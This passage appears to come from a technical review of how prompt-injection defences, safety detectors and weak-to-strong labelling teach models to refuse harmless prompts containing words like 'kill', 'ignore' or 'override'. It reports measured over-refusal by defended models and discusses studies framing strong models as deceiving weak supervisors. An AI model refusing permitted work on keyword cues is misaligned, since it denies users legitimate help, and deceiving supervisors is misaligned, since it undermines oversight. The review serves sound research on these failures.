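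*Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tests models before and after training with StruQ or SecAlign on 113 harmless NotInject prompts, each containing three trigger words. It asks each model whether the prompt is an injection and counts "yes" as a refusal, so it measures the model's judgment, not its usual replies. Llama 3 was wrong on 8 prompts before training, 14 after StruQ and 18 after SecAlign. Mistral was wrong on 3 before training, 17 after StruQ and none after SecAlign. The changes are small, and so is the test.

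The effects were larger for stand-alone detectors. ProtectAIv2 flagged 14% of ordinary harmless prompts and 54% of harmless prompts with trigger words, and Li and Liu had also found 54% for the latter. LakeraGuard flagged 9% and 59%, but Li and Liu had found only 20% for prompts with trigger words, so the product may have changed. The trigger words don't explain the whole gap, because the two sets of prompts also differ in subject. When Li and colleagues deleted the trigger words and tested again, ProtectAIv2's rate fell from 54% to 24%, so the words account for most of its gap. LakeraGuard's rate fell only from 59% to 48%, so most of its errors must have another cause.

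The defence training taught models to react even more strongly to position than to words. Injected instructions usually come late in a prompt, so a model can treat late text as a sign of an attack. Li and colleagues gave Mistral two unrelated, harmless exam questions in one prompt. It almost always answered the first, but it failed to answer the second about 2% of the time before defence training, 62% after StruQ and 90% after SecAlign. The results for Llama 3 look similar but are harder to interpret, because the test put the second question in a part of the prompt reserved for outside data, where the defences are supposed to make a model ignore instructions.

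In *The Autonomy Tax*, Li and Zhao (2026) tested the same defences on 61 harmless technical texts containing words such as "ignore", "override" and "bypass". Llama 3 refused none of them before defence training, 43 after StruQ and 15 after SecAlign. Mistral refused 22 after SecAlign. These counts can't be used as error rates, because Li and Zhao picked texts that undefended models handled and defended ones refused.

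| Defended model | General technical texts refused | Security texts refused |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 with StruQ | 21 of 30 | 22 of 31 |
| Llama 3 with SecAlign | 1 of 30 | 14 of 31 |
| Mistral with SecAlign | 2 of 30 | 20 of 31 |

StruQ's model reacted to trigger words wherever they appeared, while the SecAlign models mostly reacted to them in text about security. For example, the SecAlign models accepted instructions to override a timeout setting but refused advice on bypassing certificate checks during software development. Testing "override" only in everyday sentences would have missed SecAlign's keyword error.

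### Wrong labels and missing counterexamples

In all these studies, the refusals in the training data were correct. The models learned the wrong cue because the data contained too few harmless prompts with that cue and an "answer" label. Keyword false positives produce the same behaviour in a different way. They directly train the model to refuse harmless prompts that, if labelled correctly, could have taught it to answer.

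Suppose the training data contains harmful and harmless prompts, and many of the harmful ones contain a word from a list. Two rules could explain the labels. The correct rule is to refuse harmful requests, and the keyword rule is to refuse requests that are harmful or contain a listed word. The rules disagree only on harmless prompts that contain a listed word, so the student can learn which rule is correct only from the labels on those prompts.

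| Look-alikes in the training data | Labels the right rule gets wrong | Labels the keyword rule gets wrong |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
| 50, all marked "answer" | 0 | 50 |
| 50, of which random flips mark 5 "refuse" | 5 | 45 |
| 50, all marked "refuse" by a word list | 50 | 0 |

With random flips on the look-alikes, the right rule still fits the labels much better than the other rule, and flips elsewhere in the data reduce both rules' fit equally. Labels from the word list completely reverse this result. With no look-alikes, both rules fit equally well, and which one the student learns depends on its earlier training and on how refusal spreads between similar prompts. The experiments above suggest that the student often learns to make false refusals in this case.

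The table also shows that discarding suspicious labels only partly fixes the problem. If a developer finds that the word list is unreliable and deletes every harmless prompt it marked "refuse", the data moves from the last row to the first, where nothing corrects the student. Relabelling the same 50 prompts moves the data to the second row instead. Relabelling a prompt shifts the comparison between the two rules by two labels, whereas deleting it shifts the comparison by one.

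In *When Refusal Looks Safe*, Feng, Zang and colleagues (2026) studied guard models that judge a chatbot's replies. In two widely used training sets, replies to harmful prompts that contained a refusal phrase were almost always labelled "unharmful". Those labels may be accurate, since a reply that refuses is usually harmless. But the guards learned to trust the phrase itself, and inserting it into a harmful reply could change the verdict to "unharmful". The effect was generally stronger in the smaller models of a family, which developers are most likely to use to label data cheaply. A guard can thus learn a shortcut from correct labels and then introduce a systematic error into the labels used to train a student model.

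To find out whether a student that refuses "How do I kill a Python process?" copied its labeller, a developer can search the training data for harmless prompts containing "kill" and read their labels. If most say "refuse", the labeller is the likely cause. If there are hardly any such prompts, relabelling the data won't help, and the developer needs to add more of them. A more direct check is to retrain the student on the same prompts with corrected labels. Any false refusals that remain were not caused by wrong labels, and the results of Kim and Kim suggest there could be many.

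## Weak-to-strong training on harmlessness data

Several studies come closer to the situation of a developer with weak refusal labels, because they train a stronger model on a weaker model's judgments of safety data. To show what happens to keyword errors, such a study would have to separate the weaker model's keyword errors from its random ones, and the mistakes the stronger model copied from those it would have made anyway. No study published by December 2026 appears to do both.

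Most weak-to-strong studies on harmlessness data use preference labels, which mark the better of two replies to a prompt, rather than refusal labels. *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (2026) describes a typical design. A weak model trains on 34,000 human choices, a fifth of Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset, and then labels the rest for a stronger model. A keyword error in this design would be marking the refusal as the better reply whenever the prompt contains "kill".

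### Gains in overall accuracy

The task closest to refusal labelling is in a small study by Ye, Xiao and Hui (2024), *A Pilot Study of Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Safety, Toxicity, and Legal Reasoning*. They trained GPT-2 small, a 2019 language model, to classify prompts as safe or unsafe, then trained the larger GPT-2 medium on its labels. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts*, Jeon, Sobotka and colleagues (2025) used a half-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model to choose the more harmless reply in pairs from HH-RLHF, then trained a 7-billion-parameter model on its choices. They scored each model by how often GPT-4o preferred its replies in comparisons.

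| Study and labels | Labeller (%) | Student (%) | Same model on true labels (%) | PGR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ye and colleagues, one labeller | 72.5 | 75.0 | 86.3 | 0.18 |
| Ye and colleagues, several labellers voting | 73.1 | 75.4 | 86.3 | 0.17 |
| Jeon and colleagues, one labeller | 59.8 | 61.5 | 67.0 | 0.23 |
| Jeon and colleagues, three labellers with learned weights | 59.8 | 63.6 | 67.0 | 0.53 |

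The students beat their labellers in every row, but we can learn little about keyword errors from these gains. Ye and colleagues had 6,421 unsafe prompts from two existing datasets and too few safe ones, so they asked ChatGPT to write "safe and useful prompts for an LLM". These prompts are unlikely to include harmless questions like "How do I kill a Python process?" If the safe prompts contain almost no alarming words, a student can score well by refusing every prompt that has one.

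Accuracy also shows almost nothing about how many mistakes a student copied from its labeller. The first student in the table was wrong on 25% of prompts and its labeller on 27.5%, so the labeller could also have made all of the student's mistakes, or none of them. The third accuracy figure narrows this a little. The same model trained on true labels was wrong on 13.7% of prompts, so the weakly trained student got at least 11.3% of prompts wrong that this model got right. Better labels would have fixed those mistakes, but the scores don't show whether the labeller had mislabelled similar prompts or whether the prompts shared a word.

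Rare prompts also have little effect on average accuracy. If one test prompt in a hundred is a harmless question with a trigger word, a student that refuses all of them loses only one percentage point. It could easily gain more than that by correcting random mistakes on other prompts.

PGR has the same limitation and others of its own. Voting made Ye and colleagues' student slightly more accurate, yet its PGR fell because voting improved the labels more than it improved the student. Their PGR for a second task, continuing a text without toxic language, appears to be a mistake. The average toxicity was 0.259 for the labeller, 0.222 for the student and 0.200 for the model trained on true data. By the usual formula, the student closed 63% of the gap, but they report 0.373, which is the share that remained.

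Performance gap recovered (PGR) becomes meaningless when the labeller is nearly as good as the ceiling. In *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, Le, Cao and colleagues (2026) trained reward models, which score replies, on weak labels from one harmlessness dataset and tested them on others. One student trained on PKU-SafeRLHF had a PGR of 1,537.5%. A gain of about 1.5 points would produce that figure if the labeller were 0.1 points below the ceiling. On Anthropic's harmlessness data, the same student scored −0.39 points on a measure that subtracts any loss on the original dataset from the student's gain over its labeller on the new one.

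Le and colleagues suggest that weak labels push a student towards features specific to its training dataset. Their method penalises the student when its internal representations move away from those of the pretrained model, and it was best or tied for best in 41 of 60 comparisons. This penalty might make it harder for the student to build a new feature for "harmless but contains a listed word". It would probably do less to stop the student from relying on a word that the pretrained model already represents clearly. Testing on a second dataset can expose the first dataset's quirks, but it can't reveal keyword errors unless the second dataset contains look-alike prompts.

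Using several labellers doesn't solve the problem either. Jeon and colleagues trained three labellers that differed only in their random starting point. Averaging the three equally produced a student no better than a single labeller did (61.4% against 61.5%). Their better method learns how much to trust each labeller, after a warm-up on examples where all three agree. If all three had learned to react to "kill", those examples would include the keyword errors, and the student would start by learning them. Li and Cai prove that, in their linear setting, disagreements between labellers carry no information about an error that all of them share.

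### Confident mistakes where the labeller is unsure

Osooli and colleagues looked at individual mistakes instead of averages. They took 15,000 reply pairs from each of two datasets, PKU-SafeRLHF and the harmlessness subset of HH-RLHF, and split each sample into three equal parts. They trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on human labels for the first part, used it to label the second, and trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on those labels. They tested both models on the third part.

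Each model was trained with either supervised fine-tuning (SFT) or reinforcement learning. SFT teaches a model to imitate the preferred replies. In reinforcement learning, a reward model learns the preferences and then scores the language model's replies. Researchers call this RLHF when the preferences come from humans and RLAIF when they come from an AI. The labeller and the student can each use either method, which gives four pipelines, or eight settings across the two datasets.

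A model's confidence in the reply that humans preferred is

*C* = 1 / (1 + e^−(ℓ₁ − ℓ₂))

where ℓ₁ is the average log-probability per token that the model gives to the preferred reply and ℓ₂ the average for the rejected one. A confidence of 0.5 means indifference, and anything lower counts as a mistake. The main measure is the share of the student's mistakes in which its confidence is below 0.25 while the labeller's lies between 0.25 and 0.75. Osooli and colleagues call this "blind-spot deception", but it counts confident mistakes and involves no evidence of intent.

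A second measure, in the supplement, also counts mistakes where the labeller's confidence is below 0.25. Subtracting the first measure from the second leaves the cases where both models are confidently wrong, which are the closest thing in the study to copied errors.

| Dataset | Labeller, then student | Student's mistakes in 5,000 pairs | Confident, labeller unsure (% of mistakes) | Both confidently wrong (% of mistakes) |
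|---|---|---|---|---|
| PKU-SafeRLHF | SFT, SFT | 2,494 | 0.2 | 2.5 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | SFT, RLAIF | 2,513 | 1.9 | 2.6 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | RLHF, SFT | 2,498 | 0.6 | 2.0 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | RLHF, RLAIF | 2,339 | 45.7 | 2.9 |
| HH-RLHF | SFT, SFT | 2,491 | 2.3 | 11.5 |
| HH-RLHF | SFT, RLAIF | 2,802 | 16.2 | 7.6 |
| HH-RLHF | RLHF, SFT | 2,500 | 4.0 | 9.2 |
| HH-RLHF | RLHF, RLAIF | 2,722 | 7.3 | 22.7 |

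Osooli and colleagues examined which statistics correlate with the blind-spot measure. They had the weak model relabel the data three times and recorded how much each model's confidence changed between runs. The variance of the student's confidence had a rank correlation of 0.929 with the measure (0.893 without the extreme PKU-SafeRLHF setting), compared with 0.595 for the covariance between the student's and weak model's confidence. They propose the student's variance as an early warning sign.

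The blind-spot measure leaves out the cases where both models are confidently wrong, so this result doesn't show that students mostly make their own mistakes. For those cases, the order reverses. Across the same eight settings, the last column of the table has a rank correlation of about 0.98 with the covariance and about 0.69 with the student's variance. The student's variance ranks the settings in exactly the same order as the broader measure does. It seems to be a sign of confident mistakes in general, while covariance is the better sign of shared ones. Eight settings are too few to establish much, and Osooli and colleagues call their correlations exploratory.

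The students' low accuracy is a bigger worry. They were wrong on 47% to 56% of pairs, so none did much better than chance and some did worse. Comparing log-probabilities may be a poor test of what these models learned, because a model can assign a reply low probability for reasons of style. Whatever the cause, it is hard to tell which errors a student inherited when its preferences barely match the human ones. The figures for the most extreme setting also conflict. The paper gives the standard deviation of that student's confidence as 0.117, but it would have to be at least 0.17 to fit the number of very confident mistakes the student made.

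The student may also have been prone to some of the shared mistakes before it was trained on the weak labels, since both models belong to the Llama family. The study does not test this by comparing it with a student trained on human labels for the same pairs. It also does not sort mistakes by the wording of the prompt.

### Mistakes outside the labeller's knowledge

The blind-spot measure builds on *Super(ficial)-alignment* by Yang, Shen and colleagues (2024), which does include models trained on true labels. They trained each model on 4,000 true labels from CAI-Harmless, another set of reply pairs, and counted a test pair as known to a model if the model gave the right reply a confidence of at least 0.75. They could then find the pairs known to the strong model but not to the weak one.

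Next they trained students on weak labels, with and without a conflicting goal. The conflicting goal was a direct reward for predictions that favoured the harmful reply in one version, and extra training on helpfulness in another. They took the test pairs that a student got right without the conflict but wrong with it, and measured the share in the region that only the strong model knew. With a reward model as the student, nearly all the shares were around 0.2 or higher, and some exceeded 0.5 when the labeller was the smallest GPT-2. The share grew with the gap in ability between the two models.

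Yang and colleagues interpret this as strong models deceiving weak ones, but a simpler explanation may be enough. Where the labeller is unsure, its labels push the student only weakly towards the right answer, so any competing goal has the most influence there. One of their own experiments fits this explanation. When they trained a student only on examples that the labeller had marked correctly and with high confidence, the share did not fall. That student had seen no wrong labels it could copy, and no examples from the region where the labeller was unsure.

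The version without a conflict matters more for refusal labels. Yang and colleagues compared students trained on weak labels alone with the same models trained on true labels, and found a similar pattern of mistakes in the region covered only by the strong model's knowledge. They acknowledge that they can't fully separate the effect of wrong weak labels in that region from the student's own tendency to err there. They had most of what they needed to go further, and could have recorded, for each test pair, whether the labeller was wrong as well as unsure and whether similar training pairs had wrong labels.

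One way around this difficulty is to plant errors in the labels, as Burns and colleagues did. Another is to choose a feature that the labeller is known to react to and check whether the student reacts to it too.

### A bias tied to a visible feature

Pawelczyk, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Generalizing Trust*, came close to doing this with a feature unrelated to refusal. They studied whether fairness, robustness and privacy pass from a 14-million-parameter model to a 410-million-parameter one. For fairness, the models predicted from census data whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. The researchers measured unfairness as the difference in how often a model predicted a high income for men and for women.

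With ordinary weak-to-strong training, the student was as unfair as its labeller, but more robust to text rewritten in an unusual style and to inputs altered to cause mistakes. This roughly fits the theory, since sex is a feature that the student can easily represent.

The evidence is weaker than it looks, though, because unfairness here measures the difference in predictions between men and women, not the number of mistakes. If men's and women's true incomes differ in the data, a student trained on true labels will show a difference too. The constant level of unfairness could therefore come from the data rather than the labeller.

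Pawelczyk and colleagues also tried a remedy. They added a penalty to the training loss whenever the model's output varied with sex:

loss + λ(*a* − *ā*)·*f*(*x*)

Here *a* is 1 or 0 depending on the person's sex, *ā* is its average, *f*(*x*) is the model's output and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Applying the penalty to the labeller alone made both models fairer, but the student was no fairer than its labeller. The student became fairer than the labeller only when the researchers applied the penalty to both, which reduced accuracy by at most 1.5%.

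A developer could try the same for refusal by setting *a* to 1 when a prompt contains a listed word. Applying the penalty to all prompts would be dangerous, because alarming words are more common in harmful requests, and the penalty would push the student to answer some of them. Restricting the penalty to harmless prompts avoids this, but the developer then needs to know which prompts are harmless, and the weak labels are wrong about the harmless prompts that contain listed words.

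The prompts a developer has a labeller judge also affect how many of its false positives reach the student. In *SafeSteer*, Li, An and colleagues (2026) built a labeller by adding a "refusal direction" to a chatbot's internal activations, which made it refuse harmful and harmless prompts alike. They then trained the original chatbot to imitate the labeller on 100 harmful prompts, adjusting only the probabilities of 50 tokens associated with refusal. For a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, the share of harmful requests that succeeded fell from 4.6% to 1.5%, and the average score on five tests of general ability barely changed, at 69.2 against 68.9.

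The labeller was wrong on almost every harmless prompt, but the training data contained no harmless prompts, so it included none of those errors. It also lacked the examples that could correct over-refusal. Both models were the same size, so this was not weak-to-strong training. The main tests contained no look-alike prompts.

### Measuring copied keyword errors

A developer can use a fairly small experiment to tell which keyword errors a student copied from the weak labels and which are its own. Two students start from the same pretrained model and train on the same prompts in the same way, but one trains on the weak labels and the other on true labels. The second student is essential because training on correct refusals alone can produce false refusals, as Kim and Kim found. Lu and colleagues trace this to pretraining, where models learn similar representations of harmful prompts and harmless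 but alarming ones.

The developer first runs the labeller on a batch of look-alikes to find its trigger words. Both students then answer new harmless prompts of three types: some containing the trigger words, some containing alarming words that the labeller handles correctly, and some on the same subjects with no alarming words. Let *W* be the refusal rate of the student trained on weak labels and *T* that of the student trained on true labels. The keyword effect is

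(*W* − *T* on prompts with trigger words) − (*W* − *T* on prompts without alarming words)

The first difference removes the false refusals that the student would have made anyway. Subtracting the second difference removes any general increase in caution, such as one caused by random one-sided flips. The invented percentages below illustrate the results we would expect under three explanations.

| Harmless prompts | Student trained on true labels | Weak labels: learned general caution | Weak labels: learned the trigger words | Weak labels: learned to avoid alarming words in general |
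|---|---|---|---|---|
| With trigger words | 14 | 18 | 34 | 34 |
| With other alarming words | 12 | 16 | 14 | 32 |
| Without alarming words | 4 | 8 | 6 | 6 |
| Keyword effect | – | 0 | 18 | 18 |

The middle row is needed to distinguish the last two students, which have the same keyword effect. One refuses "kill" questions much more often but "shoot" questions at an almost normal rate, as expected if it copied this labeller. The other refuses both kinds of question more often. The labeller could still have caused this, since refusal can spread from one alarming word to others, but the student has learned something broader than the labeller's rule.

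The developer can also compare each of the student's false refusals with the labeller's label and the response of a student trained on true labels. If the labeller marks the prompt "refuse" and the student trained on true labels answers it, the refusal is probably a copied error. If the labeller marks it "answer" and the student trained on true labels answers it too, the weak labels may have caused an error that the labeller doesn't make, for example because the student extended the labeller's errors to related prompts. If the student trained on true labels also refuses, the weak labels aren't needed to explain the refusal.

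The test needs enough prompts of each type to measure the effect reliably. With 200 of each, the 18-point effect in the table has a margin of error of about 9 points, treating the four refusal rates as independent. With 50 of each, the margin is about 18 points, so an 18-point effect would be hard to distinguish from no effect. Two training runs on identical data can differ, so the developer should repeat the training several times with different random seeds. The developer should also test the students on harmful counterparts of the same prompts, to detect any student that rarely refuses anything.
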